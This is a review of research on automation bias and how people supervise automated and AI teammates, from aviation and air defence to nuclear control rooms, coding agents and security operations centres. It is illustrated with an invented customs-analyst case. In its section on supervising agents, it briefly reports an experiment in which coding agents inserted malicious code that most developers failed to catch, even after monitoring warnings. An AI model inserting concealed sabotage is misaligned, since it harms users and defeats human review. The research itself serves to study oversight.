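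These trials support Bainbridge's concern about the next generation, at least where newcomers can get answers without working for them. An expert quoted in Scientific American (2026) extends the concern to programming, accounting and law, where AI is taking over the basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers. Macnamara adds that relying on AI may weaken people's skills even when they work without it, making them less able to detect its errors. Both are predictions about professional work, and the endoscopy study comes closest to testing them.

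### Advice that looks right

A failure is easier to notice when the machine stops working. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly the aircraft themselves, but they failed to diagnose what had gone wrong. Failures of a machine teammate are seldom so obvious. An assessment based on an incomplete file looks much like a sound one, so an analyst who does not check it sees no sign of a failure and has no reason to take over.

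People often miss problems that the machine did not flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. An analyst makes an error of omission if she ignores a suspicious shipment because the machine raised no alert, and an error of commission if the machine recommends clearing the shipment and she agrees without good reason.

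In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots in a simulator had to respond to ice building up on either the wings or the tailplane, which call for different actions. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Pilots with either aid responded correctly more often than pilots with none when the information was correct, but did worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

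Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that accurate advice from an automated aid improved military command decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made with no aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best option. Hawley and colleagues cite the same group's finding that the more reliable an aid is, the more its failures harm performance.

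These experiments compare wrong advice with no advice, which is the right comparison for judging a failure but not for judging a machine. The number of errors that reach the final assessment also depends on how often the machine is wrong:

errors that get through = machine's errors × share of them that the person accepts

In two earlier experiments with the life-support simulation, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. If a machine misjudges 4 shipments in 100 (an invented figure), an analyst who accepts 75 per cent of its errors will approve three wrong assessments, and one who accepts 21 per cent will approve fewer than one. An analyst working alone might misjudge ten, so even a careless supervisor could make fewer errors than a careful analyst without a machine, provided the supervisor does not overrule correct advice.

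That average can hide a serious weakness, because the machine's errors may not be random. A smuggler who learns which paperwork the machine accepts can use the same kind for every shipment. The analyst's checks then matter most for shipments the machine has accepted, where its output gives her no reason to check.

### Three ways to accept a wrong answer

In the earlier life-support experiments, most participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the readings they needed to verify it. Incomplete checking was more common among those who had never seen the aid fail. A minority of the errors came from people who had made all the necessary checks.

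Manzey and colleagues investigated how such errors arise. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The results suggest that people go wrong in three ways: some do not make all the checks, some see evidence that contradicts the aid but discount it, and some look at that evidence without taking it in.

In the shipment case, the analyst might never open the informant's report. She might open it, see that it conflicts with the machine's conclusion, and assume that the machine ignored it for a good reason. Or she might read the sentence about the weight of the crates while thinking about the next case. Requiring her to open every report would prevent only the first error, and a record of her clicks would not reveal the other two.

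Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of good results. Someone who catches an error is therefore likely to check the machine more carefully for some time. But an analyst who never learns what was in the crates may work for years without catching one.

Layton and colleagues provide the clearest example of people who checked and still chose badly. They designed their third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to be difficult. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and the computer treated the weather forecast as certain. In the automatic version, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown and merged, although a western route was safer.

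| Version of the program | Pilots who chose the computer's eastern route | Pilots who examined more than one kind of route in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Pilots who received the suggestion without asking for it chose it most often, but they also compared alternatives most often. Several of them worked out a western route, then rejected it because it would meet moderate turbulence towards the end. They went back to the computer's route without considering whether it was worse. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

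With ten pilots in each group, the difference between four and one could easily be due to chance, so the table does not prove that the automatic suggestion caused bad choices. The pilots' comments, recorded as they worked, are more informative. They show that pilots can treat a suggestion as the default, rejecting any alternative that has a fault without holding the suggestion to the same standard.

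These pilots had professional experience and took an active part in the task. They looked at the weather and had control over the route, which they could draw however they liked. An equally diligent analyst could reason the same way. She might reject smuggling because one report does not fit it, then return to the machine's conclusion that the shipment is ordinary trade, even though three other reports do not fit that conclusion.

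One of the pilots who sketched chose the eastern route with no suggestion from the computer. He chose each leg to avoid the nearest storm and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. Another flew so far round the weather that he used 24 per cent more fuel than necessary. People can reason poorly without a machine, so experiments on automation bias need an unaided group.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias with AI, involving 19,774 participants, and concluded that explaining a machine's advice often makes the system more acceptable without improving decisions. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

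In the reviewed studies, spending more effort on verification did help, but earlier research cited in the same review found that people rely more on automation when its work is harder to verify. A participant in the life-support simulation could check a diagnosis with a few clicks, whereas an analyst may have to read 40 reports to check a paragraph. Recent studies of people reviewing AI-written analyses suggest how often reviewers do this kind of checking.

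Holding people accountable for the result is not a reliable remedy either. Macnamara points to research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome were more inclined to rely on an algorithm's decisions instead of their own. They may have seen the algorithm as safer, or as easier to defend if things went wrong.

### Friend or enemy

The Patriot air defence system is a field case in which the machine had to interpret evidence. Patriot tracks objects in the air and classifies them so that its crew can decide what to shoot at. In both Gulf wars, crews used it against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode and monitored it.

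Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged those missiles, but that it also fired on friendly forces in an "unacceptable number" of engagements, particularly during the war that began in 2003. They attribute these friendly-fire engagements to misclassified tracks. The error arose at the information-analysis stage of automation, and the system then acted on it. Once the system had labelled a friendly aircraft as a threat, the display would have looked much as it does for a real threat.

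This is the same mistake the machine made in the shipment case, except that here it led to a missile launch. Air defence and analysis differ most in the time available. An air defence crew has moments to question a classification, which is why the army automated the process, whereas an analyst often has hours or days to question a conclusion. She also has more to check, because a conclusion may rest on dozens of reports, while a track is a single object.

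Hawley and colleagues wrote their report as an introduction for commanders, designers and trainers. It does not reconstruct what the crews saw in any single incident, so it cannot show whether they overlooked signs of the error or had none to see. Closer monitoring could have helped a crew whose other information contradicted the label, but even an attentive crew could have approved the shot if the label was all it had.

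## Whether more automation makes failures worse

If supervisors handle failures badly because a machine has done their thinking for them, failures should do more damage when the machine does more. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In this effect, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but leaves people worse off when the automation fails. Wenskovitch and colleagues rely on such research to argue that a failing machine teammate will harm an analyst's work.

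### Eighteen experiments, ranked

Individual experiments on the trade-off gave conflicting results. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. These included the experiments by Endsley and Kiris, by Sarter and Schroeder, and by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch.

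Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her co-authors worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by how well participants did, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Without ties, it is:

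tau = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares manual work, a low degree of automation and a high degree of automation. If routine performance improves at each step, all three pairs of conditions have the same order on automation and performance, so tau is 3/3 = 1. If performance after a breakdown gets worse at each step, tau is −1. If only the high degree differs from the other two, tau is 0.82 or −0.82 after the usual correction for ties.

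For each measure, Onnasch and her co-authors calculated one tau per experiment and averaged them. They then checked whether each average differed from zero, using one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results of single experiments as automation increased | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse | .0005 |
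| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | 5 worse, 3 little or no relation, 1 better | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher | .049 |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher | .056 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the costs are less certain. A two-tailed test, which allows for the possibility that automation helps people cope with failures, would double the p-values for return-to-manual performance and situation awareness to about .06 and .10, both above the usual threshold of .05. The workload result is weaker than reported, because its test statistic (−1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, not the reported .056.

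Ranks also leave out the size of an effect. A tau of −1 means performance fell consistently as automation increased, whether people took two seconds longer or lost the aircraft. The meta-analysis weights every experiment equally, however few people took part, and small experiments tend to produce ties, which pull the average towards zero. It is therefore moderately good evidence that failures get worse with more automation, but it can't show by how much.

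Onnasch and her colleagues' return-to-manual figure covers only complete breakdowns, but a machine that discards the port informant's report keeps searching and drafting as before. They did include errors such as following wrong advice, but counted them as signs of poor situation awareness and merged them with direct tests of what people knew. Neither figure isolates the harm done by an assessment that is wrong but looks right.

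### From analysis to action

The trade-off seemed to depend on which stages the machine took over. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to select an action. In these, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and her co-authors concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine starts selecting actions for them.

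Their explanation resembles Endsley and Kiris's account of active and passive processing, and adds the finding from memory research that people better remember material they produced themselves. Onnasch and her co-authors recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work matters. They also doubted the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

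The figure of −.90 rests on only two experiments, the only ones of the six that measured return-to-manual performance. Their taus were −.816 and −1, and the same three researchers (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch) ran both. The boundary is a promising hypothesis, but Onnasch and her co-authors looked for it after seeing the overall results.

An analyst's sensemaking could fall on either side of the boundary. If an assessment is like a diagnosis, sensemaking is on the safer side. But if choosing which hypothesis to report counts as the action, a machine that names the most likely explanation makes that choice for the analyst, so automating sensemaking is on the riskier side.

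Manzey and colleagues' experiment with the life-support simulation gives the first reading some support, because the most automated aid left students struggling afterwards and the one that only diagnosed faults did not. However, students who received only a diagnosis still had to decide on a repair, whereas an analyst who receives a finished assessment may have nothing left to decide. If people keep their understanding by making a choice, the second reading fits her better, and the important difference is between a machine that sets out the evidence for several hypotheses and one that recommends a single hypothesis. No experiment in the meta-analysis tested that difference on analysts.

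### The reactor crews

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on tasks they had only just learned. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the experiments had used anyone other than students. Routine performance improved with automation in one of these four, worsened in one and showed no significant relation in two. The three that measured situation awareness found no significant relation between it and automation, and only one measured return-to-manual performance.

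This is a good reason to be cautious about assuming the effect applies to professionals, but weak evidence that it doesn't. One of the four experiments had six participants and another had three per condition, so either could easily have missed a real difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning also used results from nuclear simulators, reanalysing four older studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power with the operators' support. The researchers identified 17 occasions when operators had probably fallen out of the loop. After plant experts examined these occasions, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without significantly affecting situation awareness, workload or performance during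 failures. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

A third study, from 1998, raised a problem with the scale itself. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting how often, and for how long, automatic devices were active, but different ways of counting gave different answers, and they found they could justify almost any ranking. A machine teammate that searches, summarises and suggests within the same minute would be at least as hard to place on the scale.

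Their main evidence comes from the fourth study, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, where a computer system guided them through their operating procedures at four settings, from manual to highly automated. Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the pressure relief system, during which one valve stuck open. The best response was to close a separate block valve. The simulator then added another disturbance and finally shut down the reactor, so the stuck valve caused trouble again each time.

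Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload, response time and success in dealing with the fault did not change significantly. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties when the procedures were more automated, even though their measured performance was no worse. These ratings did not measure the sense of agency, but they suggest that an operator's unease does not necessarily mean poor performance.

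Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for degree of automation) that the experiment had tested a fault in the plant rather than a failure of the automation. The valve failed, but the system that guided the crews kept working, and one would expect a working aid to help people deal with such a fault. Similarly, testing whether a good search system helps an analyst spot a forged manifest would reveal little about how she copes when the system leaves out a report.

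They added that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the crews' own reports of difficulty, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal differences in performance.

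Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the analysis's chance of detecting a real effect of an assumed size (its statistical power) to 94 per cent. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time or task performance. They also objected that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of situation awareness, such as errors.

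The larger analysis mostly answers the objection about sample size, but more data of the same kind cannot answer the objection about what failed. The nuclear experiment is therefore evidence that more automation need not make skilled crews worse at handling problems in the plant while their aid works properly. It does not show how well they would cope if the aid skipped a step or recommended the wrong one.

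Findings on situation awareness also differ across nuclear experiments. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but reduced situation awareness.

### What counts as a failure

The argument over the valve grew into a dispute about what researchers should call an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that a definition limited to faults in the support system is too narrow, while one that includes every misconception about automation is too broad. They call a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power, an elementary failure. Their examples of systemic failures include aviation incidents in which the automation worked as designed but received bad data from another part of the aircraft. Their third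 category covers breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as when the machine enters a mode that its user can't see.

The distinction matters for the discarded report. If the port changes its numbering system and the informant's report receives the same number as an older one, the machine's filter deletes the informant's report as a duplicate, as its designers intended. Under the narrow definition, nothing has failed, but the analyst is still missing the report.

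Experiments seldom include systemic failures like this. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and found only two that used one. In most laboratory tasks, the machine misses something at random, so participants can't learn when to distrust it. An analyst, by contrast, might learn that her machine handles reports from one port badly, and could then check those reports more carefully.

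Other contributors moved the discussion away from classifying faults. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors researchers should focus on how an interface shows what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but the result is still unsafe. In the duplicate number case, a list of deleted reports might help the analyst more than a correct label for the fault.

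In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wants researchers to study how whole groups of people and machines respond to failures. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues (2021) in which teams of three used a remotely piloted aircraft to take reconnaissance photographs. One member of each team, a confederate of the researchers, played an artificial teammate and made mistakes such as misunderstanding messages. At other times, part of a display failed.

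When the display failed, the two real participants shared the information they had and worked around the gap. When the supposed artificial teammate failed, the participants could recover only by repeatedly pressing it to do what they had asked. Many teams gave up and moved on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault, because they were new to the task and expected the artificial intelligence to know better.

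This suggests that, at the same degree of automation, a machine's failures can be harder to handle when the analyst sees it as a teammate rather than a tool. An analyst who regards the machine as an experienced colleague might respond to a strange omission by doubting her own reading of the case.

### Conflicts the machine missed

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested automation that keeps running after it makes a mistake. In a simulation, 204 students did the work of air traffic controllers, including preventing conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. The lower degree of automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict. The higher degree resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft to a new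 altitude.

Half of the students used each version. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students with the higher degree of automation took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but did not resolve significantly fewer of them.

The delay supports the lumberjack effect with far more participants than most earlier experiments had. It also supports the idea of a boundary, since one version only helped with analysis while the other acted. But the comparison can't show which step caused the delay, because the more automated version both chose the action and carried it out. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students handled the conflicts that the machine dealt with correctly, so their experiment tests only the part of the trade-off that concerns failures. Like the delays Endsley and Kiris found, a 12-second delay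 would matter far less to an analyst than to an air traffic controller.

Griffiths and colleagues also tried to predict which students would cope badly, and when. Every three minutes, students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rating rose one point above her own average, her odds of resolving a conflict that the machine had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. The same rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40, while the same rise in trust increased them by a factor of 1.36. The degree of automation did not significantly alter these relationships.

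The trust result is surprising if trust means complacency, but Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have reported more trust when they had become better at predicting what the machine would do. In their group's earlier experiment, which used only the higher degree of automation, students responded more slowly to missed conflicts after their trust rose. The new experiment did not replicate that finding or the earlier one on fatigue. Building a warning system for analysts on any of these ratings would be premature. The students did not rate their sense of agency, so the experiment cannot show whether feeling less in control would have predicted slower corrections.

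### When more automation pays

Even if more automation makes failures worse, it can be worth having when failures are rare. Suppose that, compared with an analyst working alone, the machine gains G on each case it handles properly and loses L on each case where it fails. If it fails in a share f of cases, then:

average benefit per case = (1 − f) × G − f × L

The benefit is positive when (1 − f) × G is larger than f × L, which means that automation pays when:

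f < G / (G + L)

The following example uses invented numbers for two machines that help screen shipments. G is the working time saved on a routine case. L is the extra time spent on reopened files, needless inspections and other consequences of a failure.

| | Lower degree of automation | Higher degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per routine case (G) | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Loss per failure (L) | 38 hours | 97 hours |
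| Break-even failure rate | 2/40 = 5% | 3/100 = 3% |
| Average benefit if 1% of cases fail | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Average benefit if 2% of cases fail | 1.2 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Average benefit if 4% of cases fail | 0.4 hours | −1.0 hour |

At a failure rate of 2 per cent, both machines are better than none, but the less automated one is better. An organisation that compared the more automated machine only with manual work would miss this. Compared with the less automated machine, the more automated one saves 1 more hour when it works and loses 59 more when it fails, so the extra automation is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 case in 60 (about 1.7 per cent) fails.

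The calculation assumes that both machines fail equally often. If the more automated one fails less often, it could be the better choice despite its larger loss per failure.

The meta-analysis found that as the degree of automation increases, routine performance improves and return-to-manual performance declines, so both G and L tend to grow. But a tau of −.337 cannot be converted into hours or missed shipments, so an organisation would have to estimate G and L from its own cases.

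Failures are harder to count than routine savings, which can be measured in every case. If the analyst clears a shipment of smuggled machine tools and nobody opens the crates, her organisation will record a routine success. That lowers its estimate of f and increases the apparent gain, so the machine looks most worthwhile where its errors are hardest to discover.

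## What studies of analytic work with AI have found

In most experiments on automation failures, people watched a pointer or steered an aircraft. Newer studies examine people who read documents, weigh evidence and write conclusions with the help of AI. One large experiment of this kind measured both performance and the feeling of control, but it did not include deliberate AI failures.

### Fifteen documents in fifteen minutes

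Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, studied 800 people preparing for a negotiation. Each participant represented a fictional aid organisation that wanted to bring food into a refugee camp. A militia member controlled access to the camp and wanted his own guards to run the distribution. Participants had 15 minutes to work through 15 documents totalling about 7,000 words. Some documents were incomplete or contradicted each other. Participants then lost access to the documents and the AI, but kept their notes and anything the AI had produced for them. They answered written questions about each side's aims, the common ground, a possible deal and its risks.

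Ma and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four interfaces:

| Interface | What participants had besides the documents |
|---|---|
| No AI | A notepad |
| Chat | A notepad and an AI assistant with access to all the documents |
| Completed analysis | The assistant, plus a sheet on which the AI had already set out both sides' positions, their common ground and a workable deal |
| Step-by-step analysis | The assistant, plus the same sheet left empty, which the AI filled in as the participant discussed the case with it |

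Two experienced negotiators listed the points that a good answer to each question could contain. A language model then calculated the share of these points that each participant covered. The researchers had checked the model's scoring against the negotiators' own. The table gives differences in percentage points and as Hedges' g, which divides a difference by the spread of the scores.

| Comparison | Coverage | Psychological ownership | Decision agency |
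|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI against no AI | 3.65 points higher (g = 0.25) | Lower (g = −0.42) | No detectable difference |
| Either sheet against chat | 2.36 points higher (g = 0.16) | Lower (g = −0.23) | No detectable difference |
| Step-by-step against completed analysis | 3.19 points higher, not significant | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The gain in coverage is real, but small given that participants with AI had its writing beside them as they answered. The experiment does not show how much of the case they could have explained without that writing.

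Average decision agency was between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 with every interface. Participants rated whether they controlled the preparation, whether they could choose which suggestions to use or ignore, and whether the system constrained them. They gave up very little control, since they could read all 15 documents, ignore the AI's sheet and write whatever they liked. The AI added an analysis to theirs, whereas the autopilot in Berberian and colleagues' simulator took over some of the operator's steps. The ratings are therefore only weak evidence against Wenskovitch and colleagues' 2021 claim. A study in which the AI chose which documents people saw would test it more directly.

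The design may also have hidden a difference between the interfaces, because each participant used only one and had nothing to compare it with. The people in the flight simulator, by contrast, experienced every degree of automation.

Participants' sense of ownership fell, but their sense of agency did not. The ownership questions covered whether the preparation felt like the participant's own work, reflected her own reasoning and was something she felt responsible for. An analyst could therefore feel free to direct a machine teammate as she pleases and still feel less responsible for the assessment she signs.

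Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People tended to feel that the work was theirs when they had led the process or rewritten the result, but not when they had merely approved the AI's suggestions. One respondent wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Respondents also did not feel ownership of work they did not understand.

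In the negotiation experiment, however, participants who decided what the AI should analyse felt no more ownership than those who received a completed sheet. The AI still wrote most of the sheet, which may affect ownership more than who chose the questions. The experiment is stronger evidence than the study by Wei and colleagues, which had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own contacts.

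### The risks nobody asked about

AI support improved participants' coverage of the commander's aims, the common ground, the main conflicts and the terms of a deal, but it did not help them foresee how their proposed deal might go wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that a sheet with headings improves the parts of a task that the headings name and may leave the others unchanged. For example, if a machine organises the shipment case under cargo, route and buyer, the analyst may get no better at asking who could have forged the manifest.

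Participants seldom challenged the AI. They asked it to check, defend, correct or support a claim in only 72 of their 2,992 messages (2.4 per cent).

Without AI, people who had negotiated before covered more of the case than people who had not, but with AI there was no detectable difference between the two groups. The AI may have given beginners what experience would have taught them, or experienced people may have drawn less on what they knew. An organisation would welcome the first explanation, but the second should worry it because it expects experienced analysts to notice when the AI goes wrong.

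The experiment provides only limited evidence about analysts. Ma and colleagues recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and did not seek out professionals. Nearly half had never negotiated. Fifteen minutes is also too short for people to become complacent through long use.

Dropouts are another problem. Of the 1,712 people who entered, 800 finished and met the criteria for inclusion. About 55 per cent of those assigned to chat completed the study, compared with 45 per cent of those assigned to either version of the sheet. The groups that remained were similar in age, education and experience, but they may have differed in patience. If people who felt constrained by an interface were more likely to leave, the ratings from those who stayed would be too favourable.

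The experiment measured routine performance. It included no AI failures, so it cannot show whether participants would have caught a serious error or coped after the AI broke down.

### Checking answers that may be wrong

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 per cent were wrong because the researchers had told the AI to make plausible mistakes. One group checked the answers against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

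| | Full article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with AI explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it. A judgement is right if someone accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Accepted answers include the same correct answers, plus the wrong ones that people missed. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy therefore removes the correct answers and leaves:

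accuracy − acceptance = share of answers that are wrong × (share of those caught − share missed)

With AI explanations, the difference is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7 percentage points. Dividing by 30 per cent gives −19 per cent, so people caught about 41 per cent of the wrong answers and missed about 59 per cent.

The group with explanations kept a high overall accuracy because they accepted almost every correct answer. If the machine were more reliable, with only 5 per cent of its answers wrong, and each group caught the same share of errors as before, the group with explanations would be right about 95 per cent of the time and the group with the full article about 90 per cent. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore choose the explanations, even though the people who used them missed most of the errors.

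Irons and colleagues connect this result to the stages of automation. Finding relevant paragraphs automates information acquisition, while an explanation that argues for an answer recommends a decision. Having the paragraphs found saved people time without making them miss more errors. The explanations saved more time but made people miss many more errors. This supports the idea that a machine can harm an analyst more by recommending a conclusion than by finding the evidence, even when no physical action follows.

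The experiment probably overstates the danger of explanations in general. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. A checker free to disagree might have misled people less. Participants who were given explanations also could not open the full article, although analysts usually can.

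However, the effect appeared mainly in answers that summarised several parts of an article, and the type of support made little difference for simple facts. An assessment of a shipment is much more like a summary than a simple fact. The researchers measured trust, but not whether people who relied on the explanations felt less in control.

### Supervising several agents at once

An analyst with several AI agents has to supervise work in progress as well as judge finished answers. Programmers already work this way. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 software developers supervised coding agents on two small projects for up to 20 minutes each. They used a setup like their usual one on one project, and on the other they also had a planning tool, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents had finished, stalled or needed input.

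With the extra tools, developers completed an average of 5.69 of six tasks, compared with 4.19 without them. They also rated themselves much better at noticing when an agent needed attention. Their ratings of control hardly changed:

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Normal setup | With the extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing when agents had finished or needed attention | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
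| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeding in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Only the first two increases were statistically significant. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest gain in control, but any such gain was probably far smaller than the gain in awareness.

The developers' comments suggest a reason. Checking each agent by hand had been tedious, but it made them reconstruct what the agent was doing and why. The dashboard made this unnecessary. One developer described the change as "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to not thinking as hard. Long and colleagues conclude that knowing when to intervene is different from knowing how. Similarly, an analyst who is notified that a customs search has finished knows when to look at the results, but she still needs to know the case to see that the search covered the wrong port.

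This experiment did not require developers to review the code, so it did not test whether they would catch a serious mistake. Long and colleagues cite another experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted malicious code, and 94 per cent failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring system displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it.

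Sabotage with a plausible cover story is harder to spot than most honest mistakes, so the 94 per cent figure is a poor guide to everyday errors. The results with warnings are more informative, because developers who were warned didn't have to spot the problem themselves, and more than half still accepted the code.

People respond to failures they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay to use the tool, with average bids falling from 27 to 21 cents. But the researchers showed participants every error and then a summary of the results, while an analyst whose machine leaves out a report sees neither the error nor a summary.

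### Security analysts at work

The best evidence on professionals comes from security operations centres, where analysts review alerts that may indicate a cyberattack. As in the shipment case, but on a smaller scale, the analyst gathers records from several systems, judges whether the event is harmless and writes a report for which she is accountable.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an AI agent that searched the centre's records, reached a verdict and drafted a report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 real alerts.

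The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text in 91 per cent of their reports, but they kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommended action in 69 per cent. Copying a machine's words is therefore a poor sign that someone has surrendered her judgement to it. The published counts make it possible to reconstruct how the verdicts changed:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's verdict: harmless | Analyst's verdict: uncertain | Analyst's verdict: malicious |
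|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 alerts) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 alerts) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 alerts) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Many of these corrections drew on local knowledge. Fifteen of the alerts that the agent called uncertain and analysts called harmless involved the same kind of hidden network connection. Each looked odd alone, but the analysts knew that students on a university network often set up such connections. In another case, an analyst rejected the agent's verdict on an alert that included a link to known malware as background. The agent had reported the malware as if it had been found on the computer.

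Analysts corrected 34 of the agent's verdicts to be less serious and two to be more serious, and they accepted all 38 verdicts of harmless. If the agent overlooked an attack, it would be among those 38 alerts, which nobody independently re-examined. The analysts were not necessarily careless, since most alerts in such centres really are harmless. But the study shows their skill at dismissing false alarms, not at catching attacks the agent missed, which is the skill an analyst needs when a machine discards the informant's report.

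The analysts also deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty from 26 reports. They often had good reason to, but anyone who read only the final report could not tell that the agent had reported any uncertainty.

In a study by Banstola and colleagues, analysts at first used an AI agent on only three alerts in over four weeks. They became much more willing to use it after it started attaching screenshots of the original records. Its written results had already been correct, but the analysts could not confirm them without repeating the searches. Their reluctance seems to have come more from wanting evidence than from wanting to feel in charge, although the study did not measure sense of agency.

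Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts, and all six chose when to use the agent. The researchers estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 per cent of their time, but the estimate relies on the analysts' memory of how long the work used to take.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found a similar division between routine help and judgement when they interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it lacked information about the organisation's routines.

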